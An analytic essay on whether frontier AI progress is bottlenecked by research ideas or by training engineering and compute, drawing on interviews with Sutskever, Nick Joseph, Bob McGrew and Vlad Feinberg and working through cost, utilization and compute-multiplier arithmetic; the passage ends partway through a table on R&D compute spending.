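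The argument depends on whether research is limited by ideas or by the compute and engineering needed to carry them out. Sutskever says that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but their computers were too small for a convincing demonstration. Compute was the bottleneck then, and he thinks it no longer is, at least for showing that an idea works. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and no experiment in the 2017 Transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimates equal about two of today's. (The conversion is about right. Nvidia rated its P100 chip of that period at roughly 10^13 operations a second, so 64 of them could do at most 6.4 × 10^14, while two of the H100s that trained Llama 3 managed about 8 × 10^14 in practice.) He also mentions ResNet, a very deep image-recognition network from 2015, and suggests that even the reasoning in OpenAI's o1 did not take an especially large amount of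 compute.

Sutskever still accepts that building the best system takes a lot of compute, and that compute sets the winners apart when everyone follows the same approach. He claims only that a lab doesn't need the largest cluster to find out whether a different approach works.

Sutskever thinks the field lacks an idea about generalization, which is how well a model performs on things unlike its training examples. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He has views on how to fix this but declined to explain them, saying that circumstances make them hard to discuss. He also said his plan could fail if human neurons do more computation than people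 think, because matching human learning would then be harder.

Sutskever distinguishes this from ideas that merely save compute, such as a better value function, which estimates partway through a long attempt how well it is going so that the model can start learning before the final result. He expects value functions to be useful, but says that anything a lab can do with one it can also do without one, only more slowly. A lab short of compute-saving ideas can therefore buy more chips instead, but if Sutskever is right about generalization, more chips won't solve that problem.

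Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever softened his comments on scaling. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote on X that scaling current technology would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing.

### Did he change his mind?

Sutskever sounded rather different in his first interview with Patel, in 2023, when he was still at OpenAI. He said that coming up with whole new ideas was "a modest part of the work", and that it was even more important to understand the results: what was going on inside a network, what could have caused an unexpected outcome, and which experiment to run next. Patel also asked what would have happened to deep learning if Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed that it would have arrived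 about a year later, or a modest number of years later at most.

The first remark conflicts with the 2025 argument less than it seems to, because Patel had asked how Sutskever divided his time, and a task can take few hours and still delay everything else. Elsewhere in the 2023 interview, when discussing AI systems helping with research, Sutskever said that "the bottleneck there is good ideas, good insights". He also said that a company has to keep coming up with new ideas to keep competitors from pushing its prices down to the cost of the chips.

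Circumstances had also changed by 2025, and his interview that year largely describes a situation he had already forecast. In 2023, he called the data situation "still quite good" and expected the existing approach to go very far. But he also expected the data to run out one day and said labs would need other ways to improve their models by then. He thought the approach in its exact form probably wouldn't lead to human-level AI. He predicted that the labs' research would converge in the near term, diverge over longer-term work, and converge again when that work succeeded.

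His circumstances had changed as well. In 2023, he had access to some of the largest clusters in the world and said that hardware didn't limit what he could try. By 2025, he was raising money for a company with far less compute, so it suited him to believe that the winner needn't have the most compute. His later view may still be right, but this incentive is a reason not to treat it as a considered correction of an earlier mistake. His dates for the historical periods also shifted. PC Gamer's *Open AI co-founder reckons AI training has hit a wall* quotes him calling the 2010s "the age of scaling", but a year later he assigned most of that decade to research.

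His guess about the pioneers is harder to reconcile with the claim that good ideas are scarce. He reasoned that computers would have kept improving, the ImageNet pictures would have become easy to download, and training a network would have taken less and less engineering, until someone tinkering with it made the discovery. On this account, once hardware makes an idea easy to find, somebody soon finds it. He made an exception for the Transformer, which he said was obvious to almost nobody.

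Ideas also spread. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that if one company succeeds with a new approach, the others won't know how it works, but they will know that something different is possible and try to work it out. A good idea might therefore be scarce in the field for only a year or two, although that is still a long lead for a company.

### Fifty ideas and one Transformer

In the 2025 interview, Patel objected that the Transformer didn't become famous straight away, and that everyone came to build on it because people validated it at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer and which was brittle, without the compute that other frontier labs have.

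AlexNet and the Transformer are limited as examples here because people chose them after they had succeeded. Plenty of other researchers in 2017 trained new architectures on a handful of GPUs, and hardly anyone remembers the results. The GPU counts show that an important idea can be tried with little compute, but not that it can be recognised with little compute. A promising result on a small model can disappear on a larger one, as in the example of the two kinds of attention and their scaling laws.

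A made-up example shows how much compute it can take to recognize a good idea. Suppose one of the 50 ideas is good. The lab tests all of them on small models, then keeps retesting those that pass, making each test ten times as large as the last. The good idea passes each test 80 percent of the time. The lab wants to continue until a surviving idea is more likely than not to be the good one.

| | Each test passes 20% of bad ideas | Each test passes 10% of bad ideas |
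|---|---|---|
| Rounds of testing needed | 3 | 2 |
| Total cost, in small experiments | 416 | 107 |
| Chance that the good idea survives | 51% | 64% |
| Share of survivors that are good, on average | 57% | 57% |

Halving the rate at which bad ideas pass cuts the cost of testing by almost three quarters, and the good idea is also more likely to survive because it faces one fewer test. Having more ideas doesn't help in the same way, because with 100 ideas, two of them good, the lab finds twice as many good ones but also spends twice as much. The real problem is probably worse, because the calculation treats each round as an independent check, and a mistake in the code may carry over from one round to the next.

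The table also depends on the good idea being among the 50. If none of them is good, testing won't help, and Sutskever may well mean that most labs are in this situation. An outsider can't tell whether a lab lacks the right idea or has wrongly discarded it, because in either case the lab goes on scaling what it has.

In the interview, Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, but that the difference in what each had left for research was a lot smaller. Rivals used much of their compute to run models for customers, he said, and they also had to pay engineers and salespeople and spend research effort on product features. Patel pointed to public estimates that companies like OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that the larger labs split their training compute among many projects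 and kinds of data.

This is more plausible than it may sound. If SSI spread its $3 billion over three years, it would have $1 billion a year. A lab that spent $5.5 billion a year and divided it equally among six projects would have slightly less than that for each, and a lab that produces text, images, video, speech and software tools could easily have six projects. But a large lab can move its compute to one project when a result looks exciting, and SSI could match that only by raising more money. Sutskever's reply is therefore more convincing for early tests of an idea than for later, more expensive ones.

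### Believing an idea that has just failed

When Patel asked at the end of the interview what research taste is, Sutskever said that he looks for beauty, simplicity and the correct kind of inspiration from the brain. Artificial neurons seemed right to him because the brain has so many neurons, whereas its folds probably don't matter. When an idea has all these qualities, they support what he calls a top-down belief, a conviction that something like this has to work. The belief is useful when an experiment contradicts it, because a researcher often can't tell from the result alone whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug, and so whether to give up or keep debugging.

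Probability theory gives a way to put this. Let p be the researcher's confidence in the idea beforehand, b the chance that the experiment fails although the idea is right, and f the chance that it fails when the idea is wrong. After a failure, the probability that the idea is right is

p × b / (p × b + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose bugs and bad settings cause 30 percent of experiments on good ideas to fail, while 95 percent of experiments on bad ideas fail. Someone who was 70 percent confident that an idea was good should still be 42 percent confident after one failure, and might reasonably look for a bug. After the same failure, someone who began at 10 percent should be down to 3 percent and ought to move on.

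The formula also limits how long conviction can justify continuing. If the first researcher rewrites the code from scratch and the experiment fails again, the 42 percent falls to 19. Sutskever didn't say when he would stop. A researcher with a strong belief in a bad idea would behave just as he describes, and the people who tell these stories in interviews tend to be those whose beliefs turned out right. His record, which includes AlexNet and the GPT models, suggests he wasn't just lucky, but it is much less helpful to a lab trying to identify the next person like him before the results are in.

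Careful engineering makes this kind of faith less necessary. If the team's code is so reliable that only 5 percent of experiments on good ideas fail, a single failure lowers the confident researcher's estimate that the idea is good from 70 percent to 11 percent. A lab with poor software can trust fewer of its experiments, so it needs people with exceptional judgement to recognise good ideas despite failed experiments.

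Sutskever's account of AlexNet also suggests that taste matters more than novelty. He told Patel in 2023 that it was "a new understanding of very old things". Neural networks already existed, as did backpropagation, the method of working out how each parameter contributed to the error. As he tells it, the breakthrough was seeing that a big network trained this way could do a great deal. If so, AlexNet is a poor example of a scarce idea, because many researchers already knew of its main parts but few were willing to commit to them.

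### Researchers who left

Other well-known researchers have since acted on a similar opinion. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026 after seven years. The Decoder reported that he wanted to do risky fundamental research and thought this was no longer possible at a company that puts measures such as user growth first. In his view, all the major labs are optimizing the same Transformer technology and selling products that barely differ. He then started Core Automation, which, according to The Decoder, is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures meant to scale better than Transformers.

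Kahn (2026) reported a similar departure that month in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which The Decoder describes as a bet that language models alone won't lead to superintelligence. He wants to build agents that keep learning from their surroundings for months or years. By September 2026, there were enough such companies that Fortune (2026) called them "neolabs". Its list also included Sakana AI, Recursive Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, co-founded by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer.

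These people gave up senior positions, so their belief is presumably sincere. But they are also founders whose companies make sense to investors only if the big labs are missing something. Tworek also describes a shortage of opportunities to test ideas. He had a direction he wanted to pursue and concluded that he couldn't do so at OpenAI. If several researchers leave for that reason, the large labs must have had more ideas than they were prepared to try. Sutskever says the labs became alike because scaling was the safer investment, which also suggests that they lacked appetite for risk more than they lacked imagination.

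The similarity of the labs' models isn't good evidence either way. When Patel asked why models from different companies are so alike, Sutskever attributed this to pretraining on the same data. Labs with quite different ideas could still release models that most users can't tell apart.

He made another remark that bears on whom an ideas-first lab should hire. Patel asked what one would gain from many copies of Ilya Sutskever, and he expected each extra copy to add less, since a lab benefits most from having people whose thinking differs. If that is so, a lab can have hundreds of outstanding researchers and still lack the person it needs, and recruiting more of them from rivals with the same habits won't help much. (Whether AI systems that propose ideas could supply the variety is a separate matter.)

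Even the companies built around new ideas rely on engineers. Core Automation's team includes specialists in optimization and systems engineering, and SSI said on its website that it would solve its problems through "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs".

### What SSI has shown

SSI is the clearest test of Sutskever's argument because it has no products to distract its staff. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), estimates that SSI has about $8 billion in funding and roughly 50 staff, or $160 million per employee. That is a very high price for a small group's ideas and judgement, though much of the money will go on compute.

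Outsiders have nothing to judge SSI by so far. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a launch might be close, but none followed. SSI had said from the start that it would avoid product cycles, so its silence is consistent with either following that plan or having found nothing. FutureSearch considers SSI the most credible challenger among the neolabs, but thinks the most likely outcome, at 42 percent, is that SSI will show the public nothing before the end of 2028.

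SSI's demand for compute provides a little more evidence. In July 2025, Sutskever wrote to his team and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do" (SSI, *Updates*, 2025). That November, he told Patel that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and that access to its newest chips would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. Sutskever explained that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

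These statements can all be true. A small cluster may have been enough to find something promising, and Sutskever had always said that the best system would need a larger cluster. But the sequence supports Patel's objection, because SSI's most promising ideas now have to be tested at scale. To do that, a company of about 50 people will need more of the training engineering that Sutskever ranks second to ideas. The best outside sign that SSI has found something is NVIDIA's statement that it gained rare access to SSI's research before making the deal, but this is weak evidence because NVIDIA makes the chips that SSI will use.

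### A year of progress

Sutskever's forecast about scale has fared worse than his company. In the interview, he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", continuing to improve without becoming the real thing. A year later, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. By any ordinary standard, that is a transformation of what AI can do in mathematics, and it doesn't look like petering out. The week before, in *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) had covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and thought it possible that superintelligent AI researchers would arrive within a year.

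It is harder to say how much of the progress came from scale, because the labs haven't published a breakdown. Sutskever was talking about a hundredfold increase in training compute, which would take almost three years for a lab that multiplied its compute by five every year. If a much smaller increase produced these results by itself, his forecast was wrong. If new methods produced most of the progress, he was right that research matters again, but then the large labs did have good ideas, and it is hard to argue that the world has more companies than ideas.

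Sutskever could still defend his claim about generalization. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a lab can give a model almost unlimited practice with reliable marking, and the result may be a far stronger version of the student who practised for 10,000 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that Claude learns from as few examples as a person does, but it does show how much a lab can achieve without human-like learning. Sutskever's argument identifies the main bottleneck only if the next large advance requires that kind of learning, and the most recent one, at least in mathematics, did not.

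## Is the ability to build and run the training system the scarce thing?

Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, said of AI progress, "I see the main driver as scale and careful science of the basics," and rated both above "coming up with something totally novel" in Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025). In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that many people expect each increase in a lab's compute to be the last that helps, and that they have frequently been wrong.

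He says experiments rather than theory settled even the choice of training objective. Some early language models, such as Google's BERT, learned by filling in missing words, while the GPT models learned to predict the next word. Next-word prediction won because it worked better in practice and because a model trained that way can also write, which makes it easier to turn into a product.

Joseph ranks both scale and "careful science of the basics" above novelty, which complicates the case for engineering. Only scale depends mainly on training engineering. Running a clean ablation or fitting a trustworthy scaling law is research, even if nobody involved proposes anything new.

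His stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's early days. The company wrote its own distributed training software instead of using existing tools, along with profilers (programs that show where the time goes) that worked across many machines. The team also inferred the layout of a cloud provider's data center to get more speed from the chips. Money was a smaller obstacle than people assumed, since training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million. Several established labs had that much money and plenty of talent, but their researchers were used to working independently, and many doubted that scaling would work. Those labs could presumably have built the infrastructure too, so part of Anthropic's advantage was its willingness to commit to building it.

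Joseph does say that "very few people" can understand the whole system, from how the model ought to learn down to how the bytes should move between machines. This skill matters most when a run's loss is slightly too high and each specialist finds nothing wrong in their own area. According to Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, a summary of the same interview, Joseph's team has become more specialised as it has grown, which deepens expertise but risks leaving nobody who sees how the parts fit together.

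Joseph runs the part of the company where these problems occur, so he is more likely to notice them than a shortage of ideas elsewhere. According to Summify, he also expects further shifts as large as the arrival of the Transformer. His position is therefore compatible with Sutskever's if the next shift is still some way off and most of the gains until then come from doing known things well.

### Were the main ideas already known?

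Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, doubts that another such shift is coming. He told Sequoia Capital that someone looking back from 2035 would see three fundamental concepts behind AI progress: language models built on Transformers, scaling up their pretraining, and reasoning. Models would also learn to handle images and other media. He expected no new fundamental concept in the following ten years, though he hoped he was wrong.

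He bases this on what he saw at OpenAI in 2020, just after it had trained GPT-3. He remembers the next steps being fairly obvious to the people there, who included Dario Amodei, Alec Radford and Sutskever. They would scale up pretraining to get GPT-4, add other media until a model could operate a computer, and experiment with letting models compute for longer before answering. Two colleagues were already working on computer use. When Amodei and others left to found Anthropic, one went with them and the other stayed. Both companies released models that could use a computer, but only after years of improvement in how models handle images.

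Much of the work that remained after 2020 was research by any normal definition. McGrew calls that work "very important development and refinement of these ideas" and says it takes a lot of brain power. Reasoning, his third concept, went from early experiments in 2020 to a serious project in 2021, and OpenAI didn't release a model based on it until 2024. Whether those years count as having an idea or carrying one out depends on how detailed an idea has to be. One sentence is enough to say that a model should think before it answers, but describing a training method that makes the thinking useful takes much more.

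The plan was obvious to the handful of people he lists as present, who had just trained the largest language model in the world, but many capable researchers elsewhere didn't believe in it. Sutskever saw the same results and now thinks something fundamental is missing.

McGrew's other observation is better evidence that infrastructure matters. He says that people working on reasoning inside a frontier lab see many ideas and possible refinements that people outside probably no longer see. At OpenAI, he used to read academic papers and recognise things his colleagues had found long before. If he is right, the supply of ideas depends partly on access to a working system at the frontier, because the next problems become visible there.

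### How infrastructure sets the pace of research

Infrastructure also determines how quickly a lab can test its ideas. Vlad Feinberg, who leads part of the pretraining work on Google's Gemini models, described an example to Peterman in *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*, a June 2026 interview. His team works on distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student". Ordinary training text shows only which word came next, while the teacher also gives the student information about the alternatives, such as how likely each was.

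Google has to compute this information for trillions of tokens, store it and deliver it to training jobs in several data centers. Storing a two-byte probability for every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary would take about 200 petabytes for one trillion tokens of text. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each position, at six bytes each, cuts that to 0.3 petabytes. Whether the student learns as well from 50 probabilities as from 100,000 is a research question. The answer determines what storage system the engineers have to build, and that system then limits which variations researchers can test.

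Feinberg says his team has been through three or four generations of this system. One rewrite took about four months and began with a design document, like most software projects. Afterwards the researchers could test distillation methods much faster. They reached what he calls a dramatically new understanding of distillation's scaling laws, and he can't imagine getting the Flash 3.0 model's results without it.

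Suppose each experiment takes a team ten working days: four to fit the idea into the code, one in the queue for chips, three to run, and two to find out whether an odd result is a bug. The team stops experimenting for 80 days to rewrite its software. Afterward, coding takes one day, the run two and debugging one, so an experiment takes five days including the queue. After 160 days, counting the rewrite, the team has completed as many experiments as it would have without it. By the end of a 240-day working year, it has completed 32 experiments instead of 24, and in the second year it completes 48.

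Waiting for chips could reduce this gain. Running twice as many experiments, each with two-thirds of the chip time, takes a third more computing than before. If the team was already using its full share of the cluster, it can run only 36 experiments in the second year, and the rest have to wait in the queue. All of the improvement then comes from the shorter runs, not from the time saved on coding and debugging. Joseph thinks people don't realise "how chip-limited AI research is".

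That fits what Feinberg says about hiring. In an essay on how to get a job at a frontier lab, he recommended learning to write kernels. He told Peterman that he sees "voracious demand" for this and other low-level performance work at all the frontier labs. Almost every research project needs it, since a new architecture or a new way of serving a model has little use until someone has written a fast version. Small savings are also worth a lot at this scale. If a lab spends $5.5 billion a year on experiments, every 1 percent saved frees $55 million worth of computing.

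Fast code can also change whether an idea is worth using. Google knew about mixture-of-experts models when it built its first Flash models, but Flash has to answer quickly because Google Search uses it. A mixture-of-experts model has many more parameters than an ordinary model of the same speed, too many to fit in the memory of a few chips. Expert parallelism gets around the memory limit by spreading the experts across more chips, but the communication between chips makes the user wait longer.

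The alternative was a pipeline, with whole layers and all their experts on each chip. While the second chip works on the first thousand tokens of a long request, the first chip works on the next thousand. Feinberg had tried this on ordinary models and dropped it, because their speed depended on arithmetic and a pipeline didn't reduce the arithmetic. Later Geng Yan, from his small team, worked with colleagues on applying it to mixture-of-experts models, where communication was the problem. This helped make a mixture-of-experts design possible for Gemini 2.0.

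It is hard to say which skill deserves the credit. The pipeline technique and the mixture-of-experts architecture were both old. Yan saw that each removed the other's main drawback. That is surely an idea, but it would be unlikely to occur to anyone who didn't know how long the messages between chips took. An ablation that measured only the loss would not have revealed the problem or the solution.

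Feinberg himself does not think engineering is enough. He says his group is just as responsible for keeping training runs stable as for devising recipes, and that "you can't separate those two roles". He also thinks research requires a change of mindset that takes a while to learn. In a typical software project, an engineer can list the parts and build them in order. In research, any part may turn out to be impossible, so the order depends on how likely each part is to work and how long it takes to find out. (He borrows this way of thinking from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor.)

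For example, a project might need two results, each of which takes a week to test. One has a 90 percent chance of working and the other 20 percent. Testing the safer one first takes 1.9 weeks on average, because the team will nearly always go on to the second test. Testing the riskier one first takes 1.2 weeks on average, because it usually fails and ends the project. A software engineer who expects both parts to work has no reason to care about the order. Feinberg says that estimating those percentages before doing the work is much of what people call research taste. Faster infrastructure doesn't provide that skill, but it does reduce the time lost to bad estimates.

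His advice also has a bias, which he more or less acknowledges. He chose kernels to give readers something concrete to specialise in, and did not try to list everything labs need. An outsider can prove that a kernel is fast by publishing it, but has no comparable way to prove research taste without a cluster. So even if taste were scarcer, someone advising job applicants would probably still recommend kernels.

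### Why don't rich labs just hire more engineers?

Frontier labs have billions of dollars, and there are many good software engineers. If more engineering would speed up progress, the labs would probably have kept hiring engineers until it no longer did. They still complain of slow progress, so perhaps something else is holding them back, such as compute or judgement.

The usual reply is that exceptional engineers aren't interchangeable with average ones. Parts of a training system depend on one another. A new form of attention might need its intermediate results in 16-bit numbers, while a fast kernel elsewhere assumes 8-bit ones. Whoever adds the new attention has to notice the conflict and work around it, and there may be dozens of such conflicts. Suppose a change touches five parts and works only if all five are right. If each part has one engineer who gets it right 80 percent of the time,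 the change works 33 percent of the time. Adding a second engineer to each part, who catches half of the first one's mistakes, raises that to 59 percent. Five engineers who are each right 95 percent of the time reach 77 percent without second engineers.

Extra people help, but they are a poor substitute for staff who already know the system. They also need training, and the staff who can train them are the ones the lab can least spare.

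This reply is weak because it can explain any outcome. If a lab hires a thousand engineers and nothing speeds up, one can always say they weren't exceptional. The objection also does little to tell the two skills apart, because it applies equally to researchers. If ideas were the limit, labs should have been able to solve that by paying for more researchers. The objection shows only that the limit is something a lab can't quickly buy more of.

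A better test is whether ordinary good engineers can become exceptional ones. Feinberg gives one encouraging example, Nate Lintz, who worked on Google Search, where he focused on helping his part of the company use Gemini effectively. He then moved to Feinberg's team and now owns much of its work on designing Flash models that run efficiently. Feinberg also invited readers of his essay to complete demanding exercises, including building a Transformer and doing the arithmetic on model sizes and chip speeds by hand. The first response arrived in about a week, and by the time of the interview Feinberg was putting a couple of applicants through the hiring process.

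These examples are about entry into the field. Reaching the level that Joseph describes may take years, and we don't know how many of Feinberg's applicants will get there. Still, the examples aren't evidence that only a tiny number of people can learn the work, and the shortage may instead be of places to practise it.

Open-source software lets more people gain some of this experience. Feinberg mentions vLLM and SGLang, free programs for serving language models to many users. Working on them involves sharing out memory, balancing load between machines and keeping requests in order, which are familiar problems for people who build web services. The projects always need contributors, and he regards a contribution to one of them as an extremely positive sign in an applicant. Methods that a lab once had to invent are therefore available to everyone, and so are people who know how to use them.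 Anthropic's homemade training framework would be less of an advantage for a company founded today.

Research ideas spread at least as easily as training engineering does. McGrew pointed out that reasoning models went from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months, although OpenAI had worked on them for years. If a skill stops being scarce once its products spread, neither research nor engineering skill stays scarce for long.

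Engineering knowledge goes out of date, however, so labs keep needing more of it. Each new generation of chips changes the balance between arithmetic, memory and communication, so engineers have to rewrite kernels and the best shape for a model changes. This is why Feinberg calls the design of efficient models an "evergreen problem". A lab that downloads last year's solution is still behind competitors who are already working on the next chip.

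### Does AI still need giant machines?

The argument that training engineers are scarce assumes that labs will keep training on enormous clusters. Glenn Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's AI supercomputers before joining the data-storage company VAST, thinks they no longer have to. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026), he agrees that such runs need large teams of highly skilled, highly stressed people around the clock. The chips, and the processors and network cards around them, are often among the first to leave the factory. Some errors are so new that nobody has documented them, and no automatic system can handle them.

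Lockwood doubts that the results justify the trouble. Microsoft built a huge machine for the successor to GPT-4, and in February 2025 OpenAI released a huge model, which he doesn't name but must be GPT-4.5. It failed commercially, and OpenAI had withdrawn it by July. Lockwood notes that it cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. If GPT-4o ran on one server with eight chips and both models had the same profit margin, he reasons, each copy of the larger model needed about 120 chips. That is only a guess, since the price of a token depends on how much chip time it takes, and a model with few users can be expensive because its chips are often idle.

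OpenAI's first reasoning model was a great success, and Lockwood believes it was trained on a smaller, older cluster. He infers this mostly from the absence of announcements. Microsoft never mentioned a second giant cluster, and OpenAI never released a video about how hard the training had been. Even if he is right, a reasoning model has to start from a good pretrained model. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts gets plenty of useful feedback, while one that solves it once in a million gets practically none. The success of reasoning models therefore weakens the case for devoting every additional chip to pretraining, but strong pretraining is still necessary.

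Lockwood also examined data from a couple of dozen production training runs. Companies seemed to be training medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days, whereas they might once have trained for weeks or months. He doesn't say whose runs these were, so we may learn little from them about the handful of companies at the frontier.

He does see one good use for a giant cluster, which is finishing sooner. A model that takes a month on 10,000 chips could take three days on 100,000, in theory at the same cost. The team finds out quickly if the model is a failure, and nobody has to work nights for a month. This is the experiment-speed argument again, but the faster run requires more training engineering. At the failure rate of Llama 3's chips, either run would suffer about 142 interruptions, because the total chip time is the same. If each interruption loses 15 minutes, the total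 is about 35 hours, which is 5 percent of a month but 49 percent of three days. Labs that want large clusters for speed will still need people who can make recovery fast.

Reinforcement learning changes the work differently, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Chips generate text inefficiently, even though generating a token takes only about two arithmetic operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. To produce each token, they have to read the model's parameters from memory, and an H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With 16-bit parameters, it needs to work on roughly 300 attempts at once to use its full computing capacity. Each attempt also needs memory for its stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache, and long attempts soon fill the available memory.

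If training ran at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed and generation at 5 percent, generation would take 73 percent of the total chip time. Doubling the speed of generation would cut that total by 36 percent, compared with 14 percent for doubling the speed of training. The figures vary between systems, but a lab in this position has more use for an expert in serving models than for another pretraining expert.

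Generation is also easier to divide up, because the machines that produce attempts don't have to exchange gradients at every step. They only need a fresh copy of the parameters now and then, so a lab can spread them over several ordinary clusters. Differences in the length of attempts are harder to handle. If 255 attempts finish in ten minutes and one takes an hour, chips that wait for the last one sit idle for 50 minutes. The lab can continue training without it, but the model will have changed by the time it finishes, and the update has to account for an older version having produced the attempt. This systems decision affects what the model learns, so the lab again needs someone who understands both systems and learning.

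The rest of the work is closer to what many companies already do. Thousands of programmers run language models for customers, and they can study and improve the same free software that Feinberg recommends to applicants. Very few have kept a pretraining run going on 100,000 chips. As frontier labs move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, people can learn more of the engineering those labs need without working at one.

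## Can a better idea and a better-run cluster be compared on one scale?

Sutskever argues from breakthroughs and Joseph from well-built systems, and comparing their examples requires a common unit. Labs have one, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "compute multiplier" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. It is the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed to reach a given quality. If a model that solves 40 percent of some set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, a multiplier of 2 cuts that to $5 million. Amodei uses the term both for changes to the Transformer and for ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware. He writes that every frontier lab regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10.

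Both skills then fit into one formula:

effective compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilization × goodput × algorithmic efficiency

A lab can buy more chips or faster ones, and it can train for longer. Training engineers mostly work on utilization and goodput. New architectures, optimizers and data methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is set to 1 for the lab's reference recipe.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, they could do 7.7 × 10^25 operations. With 35 percent utilization and 80 percent goodput, only 28 percent of that, or 2.2 × 10^25, goes toward training the model. If engineers raise utilization to 45 percent and goodput to 95 percent, the total rises to 3.3 × 10^25, a multiplier of 1.53. A new optimizer that cuts the compute needed by a third has a multiplier of 1.5, without any change to the cluster. For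 this one model, the two improvements should be almost equally useful to the lab.

The same arithmetic works in dollars. Denain and Wu assume that Chinese labs pretrain at 15 to 35 percent utilization. At $2.25 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $42 million at 15 percent utilization and $18 million at 35 percent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Gains from engineering reach a limit sooner than gains from research ideas. A cluster that starts at 35 percent utilization and 80 percent goodput can improve by a factor of at most 1/(0.35 × 0.80), or about 3.6. The practical limit is lower, because every real system sometimes waits for memory or for another chip. If the cluster matched ByteDance's 55 percent utilization in one system and 97 percent effective training time in a later one, it would improve by a factor of 1.9. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,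 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about kernels. Perfecting kernels that are 50 percent efficient gains a factor of two, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

Even the full 3.6-fold gain from a perfect cluster is modest compared with the computing power labs buy. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, so that gain would equal about eleven months of growth.

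But the limit applies to one set of chips, and labs keep changing theirs. Meta's engineers raised expected goodput on about 100,000 chips from 44 to 80 percent by letting healthy copies of the model continue after a failure. That is a 1.8-fold increase, but most of it made up for losses that a smaller cluster wouldn't have had. Engineers can also raise the peak speed by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, provided the model still learns as well.

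Some labs start far below the limit. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and, according to an internal memo, a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 11 percent. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said most competitors struggled to get past 40 percent. At 40 percent, a rival could do as much useful arithmetic with only 137,500 of the same chips. Scheduling may be part of the problem, since researchers use many chips at once and then leave them idle while they study the results. An idea with a multiplier of 3.6 would be a historic success, and xAI could have gained as much by raising its MFU to 40 percent.

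Nobody knows how far better ideas could reduce the compute needed for a given ability, because nobody has established the minimum it requires. Some ideas may also bring gains that can't be expressed as a compute multiplier. If Sutskever is right that no amount of scaling would make today's models generalize as people do, then an idea that achieved this would have no finite multiplier, because the old recipe could never match it.

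But ideas that save compute may need compute to work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, doubling T alone gives 200, and doubling both gives 400. In such a world, ideas do have a ceiling, and the size of the cluster sets it. The group also offers a more hopeful explanation. Labs may have found ideas that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and might have found others if their compute had stopped growing.

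The terms in the formula also affect one another. Suppose a mixture-of-experts design needs a third as many operations to reach the same quality, but its extra communication reduces utilization from 45 to 28 percent. The multiplier is then 1.9 instead of 3. The design is still a net gain, though a smaller one than the loss alone would suggest, and someone who looked only at utilization would reject it.

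Research ideas and engineering improvements also differ in risk. A run that fails beyond recovery yields nothing, however high the other terms were. If a new recipe has a multiplier of 1.5 but a 40 percent chance of ruining the run, it is worth 0.9 on average, less than the old recipe's 1. A faster kernel is much safer, because engineers can check it against the old version and switch back if something goes wrong.

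### Most of the compute goes to experiments

Better infrastructure also speeds up the search for ideas, as it did for Feinberg's team, and how much it helps depends on how much compute goes into experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divide their research and development compute by comparing reported spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for released models.

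| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
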